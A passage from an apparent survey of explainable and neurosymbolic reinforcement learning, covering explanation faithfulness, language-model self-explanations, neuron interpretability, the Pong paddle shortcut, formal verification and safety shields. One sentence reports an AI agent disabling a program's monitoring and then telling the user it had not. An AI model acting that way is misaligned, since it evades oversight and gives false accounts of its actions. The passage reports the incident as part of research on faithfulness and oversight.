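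*TriEx* (2026) applies a related check to language models that play poker. Fixed rules compare each explanation with quantities computed from the game, such as the odds the player is getting, and penalize contradictions and missing information. An outside judge also assesses the whole decision. The explanations became much less faithful as the games grew more complex. This method can show that an explanation contradicts the game, but an explanation that fits the game may still not be why the model made its bet. A symbolic policy allows a stronger test, because the program can compare the explanation with the actual computation.

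Readers are a poor substitute for such checks. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), a language model explained an agent's actions using a path through a decision tree copied from the agent's policy. People who read these explanations predicted the agent's actions accurately. But they did not find an explanation less helpful when it contained made-up facts, either because they didn't notice them or because they didn't mind them.

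### Conversation or templates?

Fouilhé and colleagues tested whether a conversation with a language model is more useful than fixed questions and template answers. They gave 131 people a harder version of the parent's afternoon, with 19 goals, 224 conflicts and 313 ways of resolving them. Each goal was worth points, and participants had 15 minutes to find an achievable combination worth as many points as possible. A bonus payment depended on their result.

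Both groups used the same planner, which calculated the conflicts. One group chose questions from a list. The other typed questions or clicked on suggestions, and GPT-4.1-mini translated between English and the planner's formal language.

| | Language model | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 65 |
| Average points, out of 27 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Participants with the maximum | 10 | 9 |
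| Average time in minutes | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The conversation group found its explanations significantly more helpful but did not score significantly higher. Given the spread of scores, the true difference could plausibly range from about one point in favour of templates to two points in favour of conversation. Its smaller number of questions is slightly misleading, because one typed question could trigger several requests to the planner, and the average of 11.4 questions led to an average of 41.7 requests.

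In the conversation group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), but there was no such link in the template group. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that the conversations help people who use them actively. That may be right, but motivation could also explain the link if more motivated people both ask more questions and plan better.

The researchers checked 100 translated questions by hand and found 91 correct. They did not measure whether the model's summaries of the planner's answers were correct, although the model could add or drop reasons when writing them. The study had no group without explanations, because earlier work had found that explaining conflicts helped.

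### Do explanations help people?

Other studies tested what people could do with an explanation. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, people correctly answered 64.9% of questions about why an agent had failed with explanations and 26.5% without. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) found that people were better at predicting what a team of search-and-rescue agents would do when the explanations covered how the agents depended on each other as well as what each one did.

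How well people can identify an agent's goal depends a lot on the kind of explanation they get. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked people which of four goals an agent was pursuing, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. People answered correctly 53.0% and 34.9% of the time with the two methods that described future outcomes, 28.7% with a description of the agent's next action, and 22.5% with SARFA, a heat map method. The Seaquest rules explain only the next action, so an accurate explanation based on them might still leave people unsure what the agent is trying to achieve.

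Trust is harder to interpret, because more trust is good only if the agent deserves it. In *CausalXRL* (2026), participants rated the explanations for understanding and trust, with averages from 4.00 to 4.75, apparently out of 5. All six averages could have come from just eight people, and high ratings don't show that anyone understood the agent correctly.

Winikoff compared contrastive, full and no explanations for a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, using answers from 104 people. On a five-point scale, median trust in the two systems was 3.5 and 3.67 with contrastive explanations, and between 3.0 and 3.17 with full ones. With no explanation it was 3.33 and 3.5, not significantly different from trust with either kind of explanation. In two of six scenarios, people who got no explanation were significantly more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who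 got a full one. One reason for caution is that Winikoff excluded 27 people whose answers to two sets of trust questions disagreed, about a fifth of those who had passed the attention checks.

Winikoff treats both systems as trustworthy, so more trust counts as an improvement. The same explanations might also raise trust in a system that is wrong, which would lead people to rely on it too much. A better test is whether people notice when an agent gets worse. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), which warns that users may assume their feedback helped, people gave an agent feedback and then compared its old and new behaviour. Demonstrations of situations where the two versions clearly differed made people better at judging the update, especially when it had made the agent worse.

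### How much to tell

A complete explanation gives every reason, but people may not be able to follow it. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a 2018 study of 100 people in which longer explanations made participants slower and less satisfied. Winikoff's results also suggest that too much detail can do harm.

A short explanation can leave out what a person wanted to know. Winikoff's participants preferred contrastive explanations in two scenarios and full ones in two others. In one of the scenarios where they preferred full explanations, the robot's contrastive explanation covered why it had flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it. This explanation was faithful but omitted that the pancake was ready to flip, which would matter to anyone wondering why the robot had flipped it at all.

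A system can avoid some of these problems by giving a short answer first and more detail on request. In Fouilhé and colleagues' study, half of the conversations ended after one question and one answer, while others went on much longer. Giving detail on request only works if people know what to ask, and in a pilot study many did not. The researchers therefore added suggested questions, which made up 61.7% of all the questions in the conversation group.

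### Labelling each part by how faithful it is

Some explanations combine exact records with a language model's guesses about itself. Rombach and colleagues propose labelling the parts so that readers can tell them apart. In drug manufacturing, their setting, an agent might handle a report of contaminated raw material. A formal process model determines the next step, a language model judges whether the problem is minor, major or critical, and a program checks that judgement against fixed rules.

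An auditor would ask why this step happened now, how the agent reached its judgement and whether it met the formal requirements. With invented details, a labelled answer could look like this:

| Part of the explanation | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rated the severity now because the report had been filed. | Process model | Exact record |
| It chose "major" because the same material had caused two earlier problems. | Language model | Best effort, may be unfaithful |
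| "Major" is an allowed rating and does not require a report to the authorities. | Checking program | Exact record |

The proposal is a research agenda, and Rombach and colleagues have not yet shown that it works in practice. They expected the EU's AI Act to create demand for such explanations from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

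Labels would help with the Seaquest sentence too, since "because my oxygen was down to 10" could get the first label and "before dealing with the shark" would get the second at best. But readers who don't mind made-up facts may also ignore the labels. Even an "exact record" can contain an error, for instance if the detector misread a full oxygen bar as 10.

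## Explaining the neural parts

A symbolic trace doesn't show how a neural network computed a concept such as "oxygen is low" from the pixels, or how it carried out a skill such as steering around sharks on the way to the surface. Researchers have tried to explain neural networks by building ones that contain their own explanations, asking language models to explain their answers, and interpreting the internal workings of ordinary trained networks. Most of the evidence comes from networks that classify inputs or write text, so it applies only indirectly to game-playing agents.

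### Networks with explanations built in

A weighted sum is easy to read because each input has a fixed weight, which shows how much that input adds to the result. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, tried to keep this property in a much more flexible model. Their self-explaining neural network, or SENN, computes

$$f(x) = \sum_i \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x)$$

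Here $h_i(x)$ is the degree to which concept $i$ is present in the input $x$, and $\theta_i(x)$ is the weight of that concept. A neural network computes new weights for every input. The explanation of an output is the list of concepts with their weights.

Such a list can be misleading if the weights change too quickly with the input. Suppose there is one concept, $h(x) = x$, and the network sets its weight to $\theta(x) = x$, so that $f(x) = x^2$. At $x = 3$, the output is 9 and the weight in the explanation is 3. Increasing $x$ by 0.1 adds 0.61 to the output, not the 0.3 a reader would expect from that weight.

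Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore require the weights to be stable. For all inputs $x$ close enough to a given input $x_0$, there must be a number $L$ such that

$$\lVert \theta(x) - \theta(x_0) \rVert \le L\, \lVert h(x) - h(x_0) \rVert$$

This condition is weak because $L$ can be any number. Even the misleading example satisfies it, with $L = 1$. A penalty during training constrains the model more. It measures the difference between the true slope of the output and the slope it would have if the weights were constant. In the example these are 6 and 3, so the penalty is 3. The designer chooses how strongly to apply the penalty, and a stronger setting can reduce accuracy.

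SENN can also learn its concepts. A second network has to reconstruct the input from these concepts, only a few of which should be active at once. People then work out what each concept means from the training examples that activate it most. On handwritten digits, one concept seemed to respond to diagonal strokes, which are common in 7s, and another to ornate 2s. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola report that SENN performed about as well as ordinary networks on the datasets they used.

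*Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019) later found that small adversarial changes to an input could change the explanation considerably without changing the answer. The stability condition allows this because it limits how fast the weights change relative to the concepts, but not how fast the concepts change with the input. SENN thus has the same weakness as a neurosymbolic agent with learned concepts. It also can't explain why a concept received a particular weight, because a network produces the weights too.

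*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) sorts these networks into five families. Models in one family explain their outputs with rules, so there is no sharp boundary between self-interpretable networks and neurosymbolic designs.

### Does a language model's explanation predict its behaviour?

Language models will explain any answer on request, but the explanation is just more generated text. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer in a similar case. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guesses the first model's answer for a real patient who differs in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it.

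The researchers measure the improvement as a share of the largest one possible:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Explanations helped most with questions about diabetes (an average gain of 42.8% across models) and least with moral dilemmas (6.0%).

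In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one of these cases, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which killed the men again, so the stated principle can't explain both choices.

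This example suggests that the model hid a bias, but the pattern was different in other tasks. When the question was whether a person earned more than $50,000, changes in education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in race, sex or age made little difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble putting complicated criteria into words.

A good prediction score doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of highlighted punctuation shows. Any sensible account of heart disease might help a predictor, whoever wrote it. The researchers therefore replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. These are the gains for the top three models in each family:

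| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues emphasize that models explained themselves better than outsiders did, which suggests some self-knowledge. The difference was consistent but small, since outsiders with no access to the model's computation achieved between 88% and 95% of the gain from self-explanation. The outsiders' explanations may still have been right, because different models may use similar criteria, but only the remaining 5% to 12% of the gain is evidence that a model can report on its own workings.

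### Comparing the explanation with the activations

*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the reasons a model gives for its answers also appear in its activations. One task uses questions with an unstated middle step, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from, where the middle step is Ingmar Bergman and the answer is Sweden. After the model answered and explained its answer, a second language model picked out the name the explanation gave for the middle step. The researchers then used a tool that translates activations into words to check whether this name had appeared inside the model while it was processing the question. If so, they counted the explanation as faithful.

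These are the results for questions that the models answered correctly:

| Model | Explanation gives the right name | Right name found inside | Explanation counted as faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 58.0% | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 74.0% | 58.5% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 77.8% | 64.9% | 68.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.2% | 52.9% | 51.1% |

The larger effect in the table is that explanations give the right name when the tool has not found it inside the model. This happened for at least 12.9% of the 27B model's correct answers. The model may have linked *Persona* directly to Sweden and worked out the director only when generating the explanation, or the tool may have missed the name. Bhan and colleagues write that models sometimes find the right name internally but fail to mention it, which may also happen, but that effect is smaller in the table.

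For a second task, sorting news articles and legal texts, the researchers removed each stated concept from the activations and checked whether this lowered the model's confidence in its answer. When the answers were right, between 53% and 96% of the stated concepts passed this test, depending on the model and the texts. Larger models' explanations were not reliably more faithful. On news, the 9B Gemma model scored 96.0% and the 27B model scored 74.0%.

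Both tests check only the reasons that an explanation mentions. A model that sorted an article by its topic and source but mentioned only the topic would get a perfect score. The models are also small and old by current standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's best systems. Adjusting a model's activations while it wrote its explanations made only 8% to 11% of the unfaithful ones in the first task faithful.

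A model can also misreport its actions. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that an OpenAI agent removed a program's monitoring and then told the user it had not.

### Extracting rules from the weights

Distilled policies copy a network's input-output behavior, but rule extraction can also start from the network's weights. Suppose a neuron has three on-or-off inputs with weights of 3, 2 and 2, and becomes active when the weighted total reaches 4. Any two inputs are enough to reach 4, but no single input is, so the neuron computes "at least two of these three conditions hold".

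Turning a neuron into readable rules gets difficult quickly. If a neuron has twenty inputs, each with a weight of 1, and activates at a total of 10, then 184,756 different sets of ten inputs are just enough to activate it. "At least ten of the twenty" is a shorter description, but it works only because the weights are equal. Baugh and colleagues avoided much of the difficulty by designing their network for extraction and rounding its weights, which sometimes changed how the agent behaved.

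The extracted rules also need readable conditions. A rule such as "if neurons 12 and 40 are active, go up" is exact but meaningless to a person unless those neurons stand for something. The standard view is that they often don't. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) explains that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron responds to a mixture of unrelated things. Researchers therefore often train a second network to separate the mixture into readable features before they try to describe any rules.

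### Are single neurons readable after all?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that the standard view is mostly wrong. A neuron in a language model can have positive or negative activations, and Cammarata treats these as two separate "poles". In preliminary checks of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

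On this account, much of the apparent mixing comes from neurons gradually extending what they detect during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. That figure and the essay's 90% come from different models and methods, so the gap between them isn't a direct measure of progress. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job.

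Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated kinds of question, about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", since the program is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

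A description of a neuron is more useful if it predicts when the neuron will be active. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write such descriptions for neurons in a newer Qwen model. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because the comparison text is random. The researchers also accept that some neurons mix unrelated concepts.

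They also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's specialized "expert" layers raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. This suggests that a person could explain an output by describing a small share of the neurons, but in a large model that share can still be many neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted the neurons that 23 open models needed per token (a word or part of a word) to stay within the same 2.9% increase. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

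A complete explanation at this level would therefore be useless to most people, even if every neuron had a perfect description. For narrower questions, a few neurons may be enough. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. All these studies needed access to the models' internals, and in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on those companies' unpublished designs.

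### Should symbols make the decisions?

The rule-based agents in earlier sections use symbols to make at least some of their decisions. Silver and Mitchell (2023), in *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI*, propose instead that thinking consists of subsymbolic activity, and that symbols communicate, describe and guide it.

One proposed agent has two connected networks, one for concepts and one for symbols. Seeing a peach activates the concept, including its taste and shape, which then activates the word "peach". Reading the word activates the concept. The agent can add two marbles and three marbles by combining its representations of the two groups or by recalling that 2 + 3 = 5, and it can use each result to correct the other. Some questions suit only one network. People can imagine peanut butter on a peach without finding words for the taste, but they need symbols to multiply 1,539 by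 20.

Silver and Mitchell support this with brain scans. Brain activity is very similar when people read an English word, read its Portuguese translation or see a picture of the same thing, so most of it seems to represent the meaning rather than the word. Small children can also ask for an apple by gesture before they know the word for it. This is good evidence that concepts don't need words, but weak evidence that people never use symbols to make decisions, and in the multiplication example they seem to do so.

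The idea that symbols help networks learn has better support. In an experiment with handwritten arithmetic, networks that also had to identify each digit calculated more accurately than networks trained only on the results. Veronese and colleagues' agents learned faster when rules guided their exploration.

Explanation is the weakest part of the proposal. Silver and Mitchell suggest that the symbolic network could explain a decision by replaying the steps that the other network took. But they also cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that the reasons people give are often not what caused their actions. An agent built like a person might have the same fault, and its explanations would then be post hoc. Rudin's argument supports the opposite design, in which the readable part computes the decision, so the explanation always matches how the decision was made. For an agent that has to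 justify its choices, this is a strong reason to let symbols decide wherever they can do so well. Symbols are poorly suited to aiming at a shark, and for that task Silver and Mitchell's description fits BlendRL and NEXUS better than a purely symbolic description would.

### Do better reading tools make symbolic parts unnecessary?

Arguably, they do. A major reason for adding rules is that people can't read networks. The neuron studies weaken both that reason and Nirenburg and colleagues' claim that generative AI will remain unexplainable. Rules need human work and can reduce performance. Some of the best Atari scores in earlier sections came from H²RL, whose finished policy is an ordinary network. If people could read such a network, they could keep its performance and still get explanations of what it actually computes.

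The opposite argument is that a decision can be hard to read even when each of its parts is readable. The explanation "I surfaced because my oxygen was down to 10" is short because the agent's designers chose a few concepts and made the decision depend on them. In a network, someone has to select the important neurons afterwards and summarize them, and the summary may be wrong or leave out something that mattered. This second argument is stronger for now because the larger models need so many neurons for a single token.

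Tools that describe what neurons respond to could be most useful inside neurosymbolic agents, where the rules already explain the last step but the learned concepts may not mean what their names suggest. For example, if the neurons behind a car's "red light" output responded to pedestrians, an engineer could use these tools to find this reasoning shortcut without labelling every image. The engineer would still need a small set of labelled images to confirm it, because a description of a neuron can also be wrong.

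## Checking, restricting and correcting an agent through its rules

An explanation usually concerns a decision the agent has already made. If people can read the agent's rules, they can also look for faults in advance, prove facts about decisions the agent has never faced, and block some actions altogether. A fault in Pong agents shows how useful this can be, because neural agents had seemed to master the game years earlier.

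### Agents that followed the wrong paddle

In Pong, the agent moves a paddle up and down and tries to hit a ball past an opponent's paddle. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents called SCoBots to play it. A SCoBot receives a list of objects and computes relations between them, such as vertical distance. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations, and VIPER then copies the network into a decision tree.

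The SCoBots averaged 17.2 points on a scale from −21 to 21, while a human player scored 14.6. But the tree chose its moves by comparing the heights of the two paddles, and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a short delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle were 99.6% correlated. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may have made the paddle a more reliable signal than the ball.

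To check this interpretation, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. Both the SCoBots and ordinary neural agents dropped to about the level of random play. Heat maps for the neural agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so anyone relying on them would have thought the agents were following the ball.

The researchers corrected the SCoBots by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and training them again. The new agents averaged 17.5 points in the normal game and could also play against the invisible opponent. The score in the normal game hardly changed, so nobody could have detected the fault or the repair from it.

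Deleting the opponent did no harm because an agent can win at Pong with steep shots that the opponent struggles to reach. Removing concepts is riskier in other games. In Boxing, SCoBots scored 69.0 with a shortened list of concepts and 97.1 with the full list.

People can also correct an agent by changing its reward. In Kangaroo, the SCoBots stayed on the bottom floor and punched monkeys because this earned more than climbing to the child. With an extra reward for moving towards the child, they completed the level. Someone who understands a fault can still choose a bad remedy, and Skiing took two attempts. The researchers first rewarded the agent for its position relative to the next two flags, and it learned to stop between them. When they added a reward for speed, the average score was −6,530, compared with −23,004 without any guidance and −4,336 for a human.

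All these corrections required new training. The Door Corridor agent of Baugh and colleagues needed none, because people edited its rules directly.

### Making games easier

The decision tree suggested which object to hide in Pong. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) looked for similar faults more systematically by changing many games, mostly in ways that should make them easier or affect only their appearance. Their software overwrites parts of the console's memory during play. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent, so the opponent's position no longer shows where the ball is.

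The table gives typical scores for two neural agents trained only on the original games. IMPALA is another standard reinforcement learning method, used here with a more complex network.

| Game | Change | PPO, original | PPO, changed | IMPALA, original | IMPALA, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent stands still | 18 | −15 | 9 | 6 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 | 0 | 6,244 | 0 |
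| Seaquest | No enemies | 1,836 | 0 | 951 | 0 |
| Freeway | Cars stand still | 31 | 8 | 33 | 35 |
| Boxing | Player is red | 99 | −1 | 94 | −3 |

People coped with the changes better than the agents did. About 130 participants each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a changed version for 15 minutes each. Average scores rose in 13 games, including Kangaroo and Seaquest, even though removing Seaquest's enemies also removed the points for shooting them. Scores fell in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and in Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze. Everyone played the changed version last, so practice probably explains part of the improvement, but it can't explain why the agents scored zero.

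Readable agents coped better with the changes, though still not well. The SCoBots' scores fell by 20% overall, the smallest drop of any agent, and by less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. Colour changes hardly affected agents that used lists of objects, but most gameplay changes still affected them. Handwritten rules can help more. For example, the symbolic version of NEXUS collected over three times as many divers in Seaquest without enemies.

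Blüml and colleagues conclude that the neural agents rely on shortcuts. This is plausible for Pong, where other evidence identifies the shortcut. In other games, a low score shows that the agent failed to adapt, but not what it had learned instead. If the policy is readable, people can look there for the cause.

### Searching for a counterexample

Tests cover only the situations that somebody tries. Formal verification can cover every state at once. Suppose a designer wants the submarine to surface whenever its oxygen is at 25 or below, and it has this invented policy:

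```
if oxygen <= 20:               up
else if shark distance <= 15:  fire
else if divers >= 6:           up
else:                          left
```

The verifier searches for a counterexample, which here is a state where oxygen is at most 25 and the action is not "up". It checks whether the conditions of each branch that ends in a different action allow such an oxygen level. The "fire" branch needs oxygen above 20 and a shark within 15, so a state with oxygen at 22 and a shark at distance 10 is a counterexample. If the designer changes the 20 in the first line to 25, all the other branches require oxygen above 25 and no counterexample remains. This proves the property even for states the agent has never encountered.

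The work of verifying a tree grows roughly with the number of branches and their length. Neural networks are harder to verify. In a common type, each unit either outputs zero (inactive) or passes on its weighted total (active). For any one combination of active and inactive units, the verifier only has to check a linear formula. But 20 units have about a million combinations, and the 128 units in a SCoBot's small network have about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. Verifiers can rule out many combinations together, but the work can still grow very quickly.

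Kohler and colleagues measured this growth on small networks, using 500 random questions per task, and found that verification time rose exponentially as the networks became larger and slower to compute. A useful question for LunarLander would be whether the policy ever pushes the spacecraft downwards near the ground. They did not time trees, because trees need different software, which would make the times incomparable. They make the same objection to an earlier comparison by Bastani and colleagues, so although the reason for the trees' advantage is clear, its size is uncertain.

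Weighted rules like NUDGE's are also harder to verify than a tree. Several rules can contribute to each action, so the verifier has to compare sums and products over whole ranges of truth values. The policy samples its actions from a probability distribution, so the designer would have to check whether the probability of "up" can fall below some limit.

### Proving that the submarine reaches the surface

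The proof about the tree shows that the submarine starts to rise at low oxygen, but not that it reaches the surface in time. Proving that requires a model of the environment. Suppose that in a simplified version of Seaquest, oxygen falls by 1 at every step under water and the submarine can move up or down by 1. The submarine is safe as long as its oxygen is at least its depth.

This condition holds at the start, when the oxygen is 100 and the depth is 0. Going up lowers both numbers by 1, so the margin between them stays the same. Staying level reduces the margin by 1, and diving reduces it by 2. An agent that goes up whenever the margin is below 2 therefore never breaks the condition. A condition that holds at the start, remains true after every possible step and excludes all unsafe states is called an inductive invariant. It proves safety over any number of steps without simulating them.

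### Blocking unsafe actions

The same condition can restrict a neural policy that nobody can read. A shield is a program that checks each proposed action against a formal specification and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. Suppose the submarine has 31 units of oxygen at a depth of 30. Diving would leave it with 30 units at a depth of 31, so if the network proposes to dive, the shield makes the submarine go up instead. Firing without changing depth would leave it with 30 units at a depth of 30, so the shield allows that action. Under the definition in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a shield may change an action only when necessary.

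Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues described shielding for reinforcement learning in 2018. Early shields stayed fixed during training and worked with small sets of actions. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, introduced REVEL, which handles continuous actions such as steering angles and improves the shield as the agent learns. Its policy has this form:

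```
if every possible result of the network's action is in the safe set:
    take the network's action
else:
    take the shield's action
```

The shield divides the possible states into regions and uses a simple linear formula in each. People write the first shield and a worst-case model of the environment. REVEL then repeats three steps:

1. A neural network learns to copy the current shield.
2. Reinforcement learning improves the network while the shield blocks its unsafe actions.
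3. A program fits a new shield to the improved policy, accepting only formulas that it can prove safe.

REVEL does not need to verify the network itself. Anderson and colleagues report that the best verification tools of the time failed to verify any network from their tasks within half an hour.

They compared REVEL with two neural methods on ten control tasks. DDPG received a penalty for unsafe behaviour, and CPO was designed to limit it. Each method violated the safety rules in eight tasks. These are some of the average numbers of violations per training run:

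| Task | DDPG | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 4 | 673 |
| Pendulum | 92 | 9,906 |
| Noisy road | 1,130 | 8,526 |
| Car racing | 4,956 | 22 |

REVEL's proofs rule out such violations as long as the model of the environment is right. REVEL performed about as well as DDPG or better in seven tasks and only slightly worse in two.

In the eight tasks with more complicated safety rules, REVEL spent an average of 87% of its training time on the shield. In one task, it spent about seven hours on the shield and 16 minutes on the network.

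A fixed shield avoids this work but may be too cautious. In the cruise control task, a car has to follow another as closely as possible. The agent with a fixed shield slowed down first, REVEL got closer before slowing down safely, and the DDPG and CPO agents crashed. REVEL did better than the fixed shield in four of the ten tasks.

As with OntoAct's checks, the trace can show why a shield allowed or replaced an action, but not why the network proposed it. The shield may rarely need to replace a well-trained agent's actions, so the network's reasons for nearly all of them can go unexplained even though the shield's guarantee covers every one.

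### Allowing a small risk

When chance affects the outcome, blocking every action that could possibly go wrong may leave the agent with nothing to do. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a tool that blocks an action only if its risk exceeds a chosen threshold. The risk of action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\mathrm{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p_{\min}(s')$$

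Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$, and $p_{\min}(s')$ is the probability of a later accident if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. Suppose the submarine fires at a shark. The shot hits with probability 0.9, leaving a later risk of 0.01, and misses with probability 0.1, leaving a later risk of 0.5. The total risk is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059, so a shield with a threshold of 0.05 blocks the shot.

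A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. If every action exceeds the risk threshold, the shield permits the least risky one. A post-shield lets the agent choose first and replaces an unsafe choice, for example with braking or with the permitted action that has the highest Q-value. Both can operate during and after training.

The threshold applies to each decision separately, so risk can accumulate over repeated decisions. Suppose an action has a 5% chance of causing an immediate crash and otherwise leaves the agent perfectly safe. The shield permits this action every time. An agent that takes it 100 times has a $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%, chance of crashing at least once.

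Some newer shields take their rules from data. *EvoPlan* (2026) describes a program that uses driving records to extract readable rules, such as stopping at red lights and keeping a minimum distance from other vehicles. The shield predicts the next five steps for each possible action. When the researchers applied these rules to policies trained without them, the shield removed the most dangerous episodes rather than improving average safety. But a weight balances the shield against the policy's preference, so a strong preference could apparently override a rule. Marra and colleagues distinguish encouraging an agent to comply from enforcing compliance, and this shield seems closer to encouragement.

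*Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines both approaches in a controller for mobile phone networks. Explicit rules first correct any action that breaks a fixed limit, such as a resource budget. A small neural network then estimates the remaining risk. If the risk is too high, the shield substitutes the previously safe action whose recorded concept values are closest to the current ones. People can read the rules but can't see how the network estimates the risk.

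### Conditions behind the guarantees

A shield can protect the submarine only if it receives the correct oxygen reading. If a detector reads 51 instead of 31, the shield will allow a dive it should block. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) assumes correct rules and noise-free sensor readings. These assumptions are reasonable for a simulation, but not for a car driving in the rain.

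An agent can perform well even when its readings are too inaccurate to support a guarantee. Delfosse and colleagues trained neural versions of their agents with a detector that missed objects 5% of the time and misplaced them by a few pixels. The agents played about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. But at the usual 15 decisions a second, such a detector misses a given object about once every 1.3 seconds, and a proof that assumes correct input doesn't apply when that happens. Learned concepts can also be consistently wrong, like the "red light" output that responds to pedestrians.

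The model of the environment has to be right too. Anderson and colleagues built their models by hand from the physics of each task and kept them fixed. If a real car brakes less sharply than the model's worst case, the proof doesn't cover it. An agent can learn the model from experience instead, but it then has to explore while the model is still inaccurate. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the resulting trade-off between safety and exploration. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *ProSh*, use a learned critic instead of a model to estimate future harm. Their guarantee limits only the average harm, and the limit depends on the critic's accuracy.

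Finally, the specification has to express what people want. Marra and colleagues warn that a system may provably satisfy its specification and still not do what the user intended. Anderson and colleagues add that correct specifications are hard to write and that inexperienced users may feel safer than they should. For example, the specification "never run out of oxygen" permits the submarine to surface with no divers aboard, which the game penalizes, or to stay at the surface for the whole game. Both policies would pass verification, and someone would have to read the rules or watch the game to notice that the specification was incomplete.
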